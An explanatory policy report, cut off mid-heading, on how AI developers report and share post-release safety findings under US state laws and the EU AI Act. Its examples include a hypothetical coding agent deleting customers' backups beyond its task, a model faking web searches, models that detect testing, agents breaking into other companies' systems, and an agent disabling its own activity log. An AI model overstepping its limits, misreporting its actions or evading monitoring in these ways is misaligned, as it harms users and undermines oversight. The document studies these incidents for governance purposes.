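# How AI developers share safety findings with regulators and each other after release: mechanisms, incentives and precedents

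## What developers learn after release and who could use it

AI developers test their systems before release but keep learning about them afterwards, as people outside the company bring tasks that no tester tried, connect the system to their own tools and sometimes attack it. A post-release finding is anything the developer learns about the system's safety after release, such as a failure, a form of misuse or a fix that worked. Other companies build similar systems, often with the same weaknesses, so one developer's finding can prevent harm at another. Governments can also use findings to judge whether existing rules cover the risks. The channels for sharing findings are recent and incomplete. Most of the debate about these channels concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, though each law defines that group differently.

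### Why release brings new knowledge

Test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while released language models process billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. If query $i$ has probability $p_i$ of producing a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output in $n$ queries is $1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$. This probability approaches 1 as $n$ grows, even when every $p_i$ is tiny.

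A coding agent is a model that writes and runs code on a customer's computers with little supervision. If one deleted the customer's backups in 1 of every 40,000 sessions, a test of 1,000 sessions before release would have about a 2.5% chance of including even one deletion. The company would need about 120,000 test sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If customers then ran a million sessions a day, the agent would delete backups in about 25 of them.

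A small test can, to some extent, help predict how a model will behave across many more queries. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each test query draws out the bad behaviour, then extend the trend of the ten highest probabilities to larger numbers of queries. When they used a test of 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin for a decision on release, and the method assumes that users will send the same kinds of query as the testers did.

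In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI forecast how often a model would misbehave after release. They took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and repeated the count on live traffic after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between their test set-up and the live product. They calculate that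 without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5 times.

Better engineering should therefore let developers find some failures before release instead of after it. Very rare failures will mostly still be found after release, because a simulation of 1 million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. For ChatGPT traffic, the team estimated that the rarest behaviour it could expect to detect would occur in about 0.003% of conversations. The backup deletions, which occurred in 0.0025% of sessions, would fall just below a similar threshold. Agents pose a problem that chat does not, because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation, and testers cannot let an unreleased model act on live systems to find out what damage it does. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools, using records of about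 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. When that model had enough background material, a judging model mistook the imitation for the real session about half the time, as it would by guessing.

Usage also keeps changing. New applications, third-party connectors and world events alter what people ask of a model, and developers revise its standing instructions while it is in service. In the OpenAI data, rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. Attackers add to these changes. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) write in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, that a deployed system's servers, tools, filters and users together present a large attack surface. They also note that some models can detect when they are being tested, which raises the suspicion that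 they behave differently during tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

### Where findings come from

Developers' most readily available source of information is their own monitoring. For example, Anthropic built a system called Clio that groups chat transcripts by similarity and has a model label the groups. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), Clio is meant to find uses that nobody had thought to look for. Developers also receive complaints from users, and some pay bounties for reports of flaws. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares the safety frameworks that leading developers have published and lists channels for outside reports, monitoring of users and outputs,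 and routes for employees to raise concerns. Published frameworks are much better evidence of what a company has committed to do than of what it finds.

More outside researchers test released models than any company could employ. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes thousands of people willing to do this work, with more varied backgrounds than a developer's staff and no commercial tie to the developer. Some findings also start with people who never used the system, such as a business whose server was damaged by someone else's agent.

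These sources provide different evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts post-release information into three categories: how customers build a model into products, how people use those products, and the harm that results. A developer usually knows more about how its model is used than about the harm. An executive of the security company Mitiga makes a similar point about agents in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He says the vendor has the record of the agent's steps, while the customer has the logs of the systems it acted on. He has security services to sell, but his description is broadly accurate. In the backup case, the customer discovers an empty folder, and only the developer can see that the same thing has happened in hundreds of other sessions.

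### What each party would need to know

Suppose the developer traces the deletions to full disks. When the disk fills up during a task, the agent frees space by deleting large, old files, such as backups. The developer then blocks every deletion outside the project folder unless the user confirms it, and the losses stop. Its finding has four parts (the event, its severity, the cause and the fix), and other parties need different amounts of detail about each.

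| | Event | Severity | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Product, version, dates, number of sessions | Who lost data, and whether any essential service did | Enough to judge whether other products share it | Proof that it works and has reached all users |
| Rival developer | The trigger; no customer names | The rate, to decide how urgently to look | Full technical detail | Full detail, including fixes that failed |
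| Customer | Whether its own sessions were among them | What it lost and whether it can recover it | Whether its own set-up sets off the fault | What to install, and what to switch off until then |
| Public | That it happened, and in which product | The overall scale | A plain account | Whether the product is now safe to use |

The entries on cause and fix in the rival's column are the most likely to prevent further harm, provided that the rival's agent has the same fault. Bommasani and colleagues report that flaws in one general-purpose model often turn up in others, and that jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) written for one model frequently work on other companies' models. Whether a habit of deleting backups would carry over depends on its cause. Any company's agent might well learn the habit if it is trained to finish tasks on a full disk. A rival would learn little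 from a fault caused by a single badly worded instruction used only in this product.

Customers cannot assume that anyone will tell them about incidents. Participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendor responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

### Incidents, near misses and lessons

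An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a safety limit. Each law defines its own narrower class of incidents that companies must report. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of NIST workshop slides, separates attacks on an AI system from harm from its misuse or malfunction. The lost backups are a malfunction because nobody breached the system's security.

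A near miss is an event that caused no harm or breach but easily could have. If the agent issues the command to delete and the customer's computer happens to block it, the developer learns almost as much as it would from a real loss.

US federal guidance of October 2026 added the term "control incident" for significant uninstructed actions by an AI agent that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The official phrase is "SI control incident", because US agencies now write "super intelligence" for AI. As the National Law Review explains, an action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The term could therefore cover an agent that deletes backups on its own, against the limits of its task, but not one that deletes them because an attacker hid an instruction in a web page, even though the customer's loss is the same.

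The lesson is the part of a finding that another developer can act on: what failed, why, and what fixed it. A company can share the lesson of the full disk without naming any customers, and often without naming itself. A report that gives only the date, the product and the number of people affected can satisfy a legal duty without including the lesson.

### Reporting, sharing and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, distinguishes three activities that people often group together as "incident reporting". Incident reporting goes one way, from a company to an authority, after an event that meets a set definition, and is usually required by law. Information sharing goes both ways, continues whether or not anything has gone wrong, and is meant to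 prevent future failures. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it while the event is still going on.

In the backup case, the developer responds by stopping the deletions and helping customers restore their files. It reports by notifying a government body, and it shares by telling rivals the cause and the fix and hearing about their failures in return. A company can do any one of these well and neglect the others. Even how to respond is unsettled for failures without an attacker. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to adapt the agency's standard incident-response guide to cover cyberattacks on AI systems, but a part on misuse and malfunction is still only a possibility.

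The Forum would have companies share near misses voluntarily, and it warns that they will share less with one another if doing so can trigger a duty to report. Its members would bear that duty, so they have an interest in keeping it narrow. The worry is still reasonable, because a company's lawyers will check whether sharing would trigger the duty before its engineers speak. Reporting and sharing are also less separate than the Forum's scheme suggests. Bommasani and colleagues propose that agencies could keep developers' reports confidential and still pass anonymised findings to other companies.

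### Regulators and testing institutes

The consequences of reporting a safety failure depend heavily on which part of government receives the report. A regulator can investigate and punish a company, so a developer that reports a failure may be supplying the evidence for its own fine. A testing institute examines models and advises on risks but cannot fine anyone. Reporting to it is less risky for the developer, at least where the institute does not pass the information to a regulator. But the institute cannot compel a company to report or order it to withdraw a product.

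Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office and can fine the companies that provide them. For "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, the Act requires monitoring after release and reports of serious incidents (*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, 2026). National market surveillance authorities oversee these duties.

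The United States has no single AI regulator. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business conduct, and state attorneys general enforce state laws, including California's law on frontier models. The testing institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of NIST and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until 2026. It runs secure tests of frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Companies that follow the October guidance would voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the National Security Agency, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Neither body regulates AI companies. Cyber incident reports go to a separate agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure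 Security Agency (CISA).

Britain divides its powers over AI among existing regulators, including the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data and Ofcom for online safety. Its AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests frontier models but cannot fine their developers.

### Who pays for telling

The developer in the backup case has the session records and knows the cause and the fix. Sharing this information would take its engineers' and lawyers' time, and may lead to a fine, lawsuits or lost customers and help competitors. Suppose four rivals sell agents that have the same fault and are used about as much. Once the developer has fixed its own product, sharing what it learned could only prevent deletions for its rivals' customers. The developer would gain almost nothing from sharing unless the rivals shared their own findings in return.

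Developers hold the best evidence of how their models behave in use, and outsiders can only partly make up for not having it. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with a public collection of older chats instead of OpenAI's private records, the results were still informative, but the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

There are four competing positions on how developers should share their findings. Some people want the law to require developers to report serious incidents to government. Others want developers to report in confidence and be protected from punishment if they do so in good faith. A third group wants companies to exchange findings through their own industry body, separate from the authorities. A fourth wants everyone to be able to see the failures, whether the company, an outside researcher or an employee publishes them.

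A government can combine these mechanisms. It could require a report whenever customers lose data, and it could open a confidential channel for near misses. An industry body could circulate the technical fix, and the developer could publish a notice for its users. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a similar mix, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users.

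## The case for a legal duty to report to government

Under a legal duty to report, a company can't choose whether to tell the government that its AI system failed. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that impose this duty on frontier developers. As of November 2026, only California's law and one of the EU's two duties apply. The American laws mainly cover deaths, injuries, billion-dollar losses and models that deceive their developers, so they leave out most of what developers learn after release.

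### Why supporters want a duty

The developer in the backup case could publish a full account of the deletions, announce the fix without saying how many customers lost data, or publish nothing. Supporters of a duty expect companies to leave out whatever embarrasses them, which is often what a government most needs to know. A milder version of this view appears in the findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. Lawmakers credited the major developers with publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not every developer's reporting was consistent and sufficient. They concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised. The findings also cite the report by Bommasani and colleagues, who favour mandatory reports from developers.

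The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants the UK government to learn of new kinds of harm through established reporting processes and "not through the news". GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, describes recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, some of them during testing. The public learned of these incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the breached companies and the developers themselves. Kara treats this as a sign of gaps in the reporting laws, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because those laws keep reports confidential. The public would not have seen a report even if a developer had filed one on time.

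Supporters also argue that a single agency can see patterns that no company can. Suppose five companies each see an agent switch off its own activity log three times in a month. Each company could reasonably attribute its three cases to a quirk of its own product. An agency that received all 15 reports would have good reason to look for a common cause, such as a training method that all five use. In March 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was already calling for a standard framework, and its researchers noted that the United States had no concerted effort to compile AI incidents. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), institutions can use such information to prevent repeats, spot new risks, check whether safeguards work and estimate risks for insurance. Most of these uses require companies to describe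 similar events in similar terms, which is easier to achieve with a compulsory form.

Some supporters argue that the stakes alone justify a legal duty to report. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classes frontier AI as "security-critical", alongside civilian nuclear power, aviation and biological research that could be misused to cause mass harm. Under its proposal, developers would have to notify a government agency of incidents after deployment, and the agency would help revise their safety procedures. The comparison with nuclear power is only a partly convincing defence of existing laws, because a nuclear regulator can order changes at a plant, whereas SB 53 gives the office that receives reports no power to order changes to a model.

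The last argument is that a legal duty makes it less commercially risky for a developer to disclose a fault. If one of five developers with the deletion fault announces it, customers may move to the other four, whose agents delete just as many files. When all five must report by the same deadline, reporting no longer makes one company look more careless than the rest. The deadline also changes the advice of the company's lawyers, who might otherwise recommend waiting. All of this depends on each developer expecting the others to comply. If four of the five expect to get away with silence, the one that reports may still lose customers to them.

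### Three American states, one definition

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois then passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

All three laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only a large one can be fined under these laws for failing to.

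The duty covers "critical safety incidents", which the three laws define in almost identical words. An event qualifies if:

- someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm;
- loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury; or
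- the model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or assault without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

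Only the item on deception requires no harm. The theft of a model's weights is reportable under these laws only if someone is hurt or the theft leads to a catastrophe. The whistleblower section of California's SB 53 uses a slightly wider definition that also covers theft that causes property damage.

The laws differ more on timing. In California a developer has 15 days from "discovering" the incident, and could argue that it did not discover the incident until its own investigation ended. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In all three states a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

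In California, reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through an online portal that is also open to the public, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. New York's reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. In Illinois, developers must report to both the state emergency agency and the attorney general, the only official who can sue them for penalties under the state's Act. New York initially separates receiving reports from suing for penalties, but its new office must consider passing reports to the attorney general.

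Each state exempts the reports from its public-records law. Having an incident does not in itself break any of these laws. The penalties are for failures such as failing to report, making misleading statements or ignoring the company's own published safety framework. A truthful report could still show that the company ignored its framework, and the reporting sections do not stop officials from using the report as evidence against the company.

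The reports do not have to include much detail. A developer must give the date, the reasons why the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it. The official form also includes a question about whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. The developer does not have to give the cause or the fix, and amending the report when it learns more is optional. New York could close this gap because its new office can require follow-up reports by rule, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

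### The EU's lower threshold

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, falls into this category. Providers of these models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

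The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and completed in July 2025, defines "undue delay" in days. A developer that signs the Code promises to file a first report within 2 days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Theft of the model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if no one is hurt. The developer must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports must analyse the root cause and describe any related pattern of near misses, so they are much more likely than an American state report to show what can be learned from the incident. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must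 still show that it meets the duty in Article 55 some other way.

Article 73 separately requires the provider of a high-risk system to report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened, and then to investigate. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, is often a different company from the developer of the model inside it, and the developer might hear of the failure only when the provider asks for help.

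| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Article 55 and Code | EU Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, November 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Incident duty expected from January 2028 | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Starts December 2027 or August 2028, by type of system |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems |
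| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same | Same | Serious incident; the Code adds cybersecurity breaches | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | National market surveillance authority |
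| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt | Exempt | Officials must protect confidential information | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by each member state |

The Illinois date is uncertain because the Act sets 1 January 2028 as the start date for published frameworks and yearly audits but gives none in its section on incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists incident reports among the duties that begin on that date. The dates for Article 73 reflect an EU amendment of July 2026 that postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

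### What government has to send back

All three states must produce a yearly summary of the incidents they have reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. California's first is due on 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, lists the Legislature as the recipient, and SB 53 requires that the summary also go to the governor. New York's summaries begin in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029, and both must include any changes to the law that the agency recommends.

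No state has to send anything to other developers, and any that read the summaries would get the news late. A California incident discovered on 2 January 2027 could first appear in the January 2028 summary, when rivals might have been running agents with the same fault for a year. The summaries must also leave out trade secrets and anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity, which could exclude much of the technical detail rivals need. Because few companies train models above the threshold, an agency with only one or two incidents to describe may have to be vague to avoid identifying anyone.

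The EU duties do not fill this gap. Under Article 73, national authorities must notify the Commission of serious incidents, but neither they nor the AI Office has to share what they learn with other companies. GovAI's brief makes the same criticism. The EU rules also do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. For now, the pattern that an agency could see across five companies would help the other four only if officials chose to tell them.

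### The deleted backups under each law

Suppose the coding agent deleted backups in 25 sessions a day for 30 days before the developer noticed, causing 750 losses. In California, New York and Illinois, the developer would almost certainly have nothing to report. Nobody was hurt, and the agent did not deceive its developer. Even if a court treated all 750 losses as a single incident, they would have to average more than $1.3 million each to exceed $1 billion. The state would also have to show that an agent that deletes files outside its task has "evaded the control" of its user.

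The answer changes if one of the customers is a hospital and a patient is injured because doctors cannot open her records. All three states require developers to report loss of control that causes bodily injury. But none of the laws defines loss of control, and the developer's lawyers could describe the deletion as an ordinary software fault.

Under Article 55, the duty to report depends on whether losing the files counts as serious harm to property. Losing one small firm's folder probably would not. Losing a large company's records might, and a developer that had signed the Code would then have 15 days to report it. If the files were used to run a water network and their loss caused a serious and irreversible disruption, the developer would have 2 days. Article 73 would not normally apply, even after it takes effect, because a general coding agent is not a high-risk system unless someone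 sells it for a high-risk use.

No regime requires a report when the customer's computer happens to block the deletion. In the most likely version of the backup case, there are hundreds of modest losses and a fix that every rival could use. The American states do not require a report of that either, and quite possibly neither does the EU.

### Proposals in Washington and Canberra

The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create a national duty for certain large developers to manage risks, undergo independent audits and report serious safety incidents. The compliance company RadarFirst expects Congress to keep debating the reporting thresholds, the timelines and whether the law would override state rules. An AI Incident Reporting Act, proposed in June 2026, has not become law either.

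Australia may go further. In November 2026 its government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying a Guardian report. This commits it only to consider a reporting duty with set deadlines. The duty could cover improper behaviour by a model as well as cyber incidents that involve autonomous agents. "Improper behaviour" might include the deleted backups, since the term does not depend on deaths or a dollar figure. The prime minister also promised a new AI safety regulator, so reports would go to a specialist body. Officials will consider a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. That offence could discourage reporting, because a developer's report might be used as evidence to prosecute it.

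### Does the White House demand bind anyone?

In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. The demand followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications through a State Department website. Aydogan (2026), citing Axios in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the task force called the process a national security obligation and said it was not voluntary. Its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, writes that the demand covers "any instances of rogue behavior" and calls it a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

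A White House statement cannot by itself create a legal duty for private companies. The president needs authority from a statute or the Constitution, and neither account identifies any. The Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information about industries important to national defence, may provide it. In 2023 President Biden used the act to order developers to report on the training and testing of their largest models, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A new order under the act could give the October demand some legal force, though companies might challenge it in court.

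Until then, the demand is better understood as political pressure, which may still work on companies that sell to the government and want its goodwill. It appears to cover much more than the state laws do. An agent that deletes backups on its own initiative could easily count as "rogue", but a company that did not report it would face no stated penalty.

Federal guidance could become legally binding through state law. California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least as strict as SB 53's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules. If the developer then fails to comply with it, it violates California law, even if the federal document is voluntary.

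### Are the triggers too narrow?

Many critics who accept a duty in principle think the American laws require too little. A California Assembly committee analysis records how legislators narrowed SB 53 to meet its opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the computing threshold, dropped independent audits and tightened definitions. State officials later said that a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents during testing did not meet the reporting threshold, although OpenAI did notify EU authorities.

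Defenders of a narrow start can reply that a new office needs time to learn how to read reports, and that lawmakers can widen the duty later. California's arrangements for widening it are poor. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review every year the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but not the definition of a critical safety incident. By contrast, the yearly reports in New York and Illinois can include recommendations to change any part of the law.

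GovAI's brief recommends that mandatory reporting also cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, as well as near misses. The argument for including near misses is strong. If an agent tries to disable a hospital's records and only a password stops it, regulators and developers can learn as much from that attempt as from a successful one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* likewise counts events that could have caused harm as incidents.

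The gap on internal use is smaller under state law than the recommendation implies. The states' definitions do not require the model to have been released, and the reporting form has a place for incidents from internal use. Large developers must also send regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The main reason an incident inside the company would not have to be reported is that it is not severe enough.

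The severity threshold also limits the near-miss proposal. If lawmakers extended the duty to events that nearly became critical safety incidents, developers would have to report the blocked attack on the hospital but not the loss of backups at 750 small firms. Covering those losses would require a lower threshold for harm, or a rule based on what the agent did and how often.

### Would a wider duty bury the agency in reports?

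A company that can be fined for failing to report, but not for reporting too much, has a reason to report everything. If the developer had to file a separate report for each deletion, one fault causing 25 deletions a day would produce more than 9,000 reports a year. Agency staff might then miss the report that matters. This is unlikely under the current American thresholds, but it would be a real risk if the duty included near misses.

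Lawmakers can avoid most of it by requiring one report for each fault, with a count of the affected sessions. The EU Code already lets developers combine similar incidents in one report. Companies could report near misses in periodic summaries, much as they already do for internal-use risk in the states, while deaths and continuing attacks would keep the short deadlines. Companies would still decide which near misses to record, and a fine does little to improve that judgement when nobody outside the company can check it.

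Short deadlines can also force a developer to report an incident before it knows the cause. For example, it can report within 72 hours that backups are disappearing, but it may need weeks to discover that full disks are responsible. Requiring a quick notice and then a final report, as the EU Code does, gives regulators both an early warning and an explanation. The state laws require only the quick notice.

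### Must one incident go to five offices?

An incident that met every law's reporting threshold could require reports to one office in California, one in New York, two in Illinois and the AI Office in Brussels. If the lost files contained personal data, the customer that controlled the data might also have to file a notice within 72 hours under EU data protection law. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act, she said it created "a unified benchmark" with California, as eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports. Lawyers at Wiley saw the act as another unique state standard and pointed to its 72-hour deadline.

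Among the states this is mostly a nuisance, because they share a definition and a developer can prepare one short report within 72 hours and send it to all of them. Each law also allows a federal standard to replace the state's reporting rules, but the terms differ. Developers would still have to send New York a copy of every federal report. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required independent audits, so the voluntary guidance of October 2026 would be unlikely to qualify there. If a developer's contract with a federal agency strictly conflicts with SB 53, the contract takes precedence over the state law.

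The differences between the United States and the EU are harder to reconcile, because the same event can be reportable under EU law but not under California's. A company can satisfy both sets of rules by reporting to both governments, but its lawyers may hesitate to volunteer to one a report it legally owes only to the other, particularly when reporting brings no protection from penalties. GovAI's brief proposes that governments test such protection through safe harbours, alongside the wider duty.

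## The case for confidential reporting protected from punishment

A law can make a developer file a report, but it can do much less to make the report candid. Supporters of protected reporting believe companies will explain their failures fully only if nobody can use the explanation to punish them. They favour a safe harbour, which limits penalties or liability for those who report in good faith and meet set conditions. As of November 2026, neither the American state laws on frontier models nor the EU's reporting duties include one.

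### What a candid report gives away

Suppose the developer of the coding agent investigates the deleted backups and learns that two of its engineers had seen the agent delete old files in a trial three months before release. They had judged the behaviour too rare to delay the launch. A rival would want to know this, because its own engineers may have dismissed the same warning. A customer who lost data would want to know it too, because negligence is much easier to prove if the company's staff knew about the fault before release. A prosecutor would look for the same evidence, so the company's lawyers have a good reason to leave the engineers out of the report. California's law would not require the company to mention them, even if it covered the deletions.

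Lawyers can also keep the whole investigation confidential. In the United States, attorney–client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from a court, and it can cover an internal investigation that lawyers direct. National Law Review advises companies to structure investigations of AI incidents this way where appropriate. But most US courts hold that a company gives up the privilege if it voluntarily gives a privileged document to a government agency. Unless a statute provides otherwise, a developer that shares its most useful analysis with the government may have to give it to the people suing it too.

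*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes an early version of this argument. It lists legal liability as one of four reasons a developer might not report, along with loss of trade secrets, damage to its reputation and fear that competitors will stay silent. It also warns that a duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Three of the paper's ten contributors worked at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from legal protection. The concern about testing is still serious, because a developer that tests less rigorously will find fewer faults to report.

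Federal enforcement is also becoming better organised. On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The department's memorandum names foreign states, criminal organisations and companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct, so an honest developer with a faulty product is not an obvious target. The task force will write guidance on evaluating companies' compliance measures, which could include credit for self-reporting. Until that guidance exists, a cautious lawyer will probably assume that a frank report carries some risk.

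None of this proves that fear of liability keeps AI companies quiet. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that OpenAI and other firms often disclosed breakouts by their agents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. The best-known case, the attack on Hugging Face, happened during testing, not after release. Fear of lawsuits could explain the delays, but so could embarrassment or a slow investigation. A safe harbour would help only with the fear of lawsuits, unless it also kept the company's name confidential, which could reduce embarrassment.

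### Proposals for a national hub

*Message Incoming*, a 2024 memo by Croxton, Robusto and colleagues for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incident reports. Congress would create the hub, and NIST would probably run it because it has good relations with the industry and does not enforce rules against it. Companies, researchers and members of the public could report both harms and events that could plausibly have led to harm. The deleted backups would qualify, and so would a deletion that the customer's computer blocked. The form would allow a lot of detail but require very little, and reporters could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. The hub would cost an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year.

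In return for reporting, companies could see the hub's data earlier or in more detail than non-contributors. A company that refused to let other contributors see its report would lose this access, but it could share a redacted, anonymous version to keep it. The developer in the backup case would have a reason to report even after fixing its own product, because sharing the lesson about full disks would let it learn from its rivals' failures.

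*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto's memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the same hub. He helped write both memos, so they count as one proposal. He argues that a statute would give the hub a secure future and allow strict confidentiality guarantees. He writes that existing databases lack these guarantees and mostly collect incidents the media have already covered. He also supported two congressional efforts in 2024 that did not become law, one to set up a public incident database and another to require a report on creating one.

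The hub would keep reports confidential but offer developers little protection from punishment. Neither memo proposes waiving liability. Croxton and colleagues even suggest that the hub's staff might pass incidents to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. They add that "steps should be taken to minimize retribution" against companies that came forward, but do not specify the steps. The developer would have to trust the Commission not to act after learning from the hub about 750 customers with lost files, and most company lawyers would want a stronger assurance.

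Kolt and colleagues propose that governments introduce liability safe harbours by regulation, modelled on those in environmental and financial law, and punish companies that misreport deliberately or through negligence. Governments would learn which company had reported, while rivals and outside experts would receive de-identified versions. Only developers that contributed information would receive any. If governments did not regulate, developers could pay a bond in advance and get it back in stages as they took part in reporting in good faith.

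Kolt and colleagues' plan for protecting trade secrets could remove the most useful part of a finding. A report to rivals would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's training methods. If an agent learned to delete backups because its training rewarded it for finishing tasks on a full disk, the report would omit the cause. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that information about risks overlaps with information about development, but they do not draw a precise line between them.

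### Separating reports from liability in Europe

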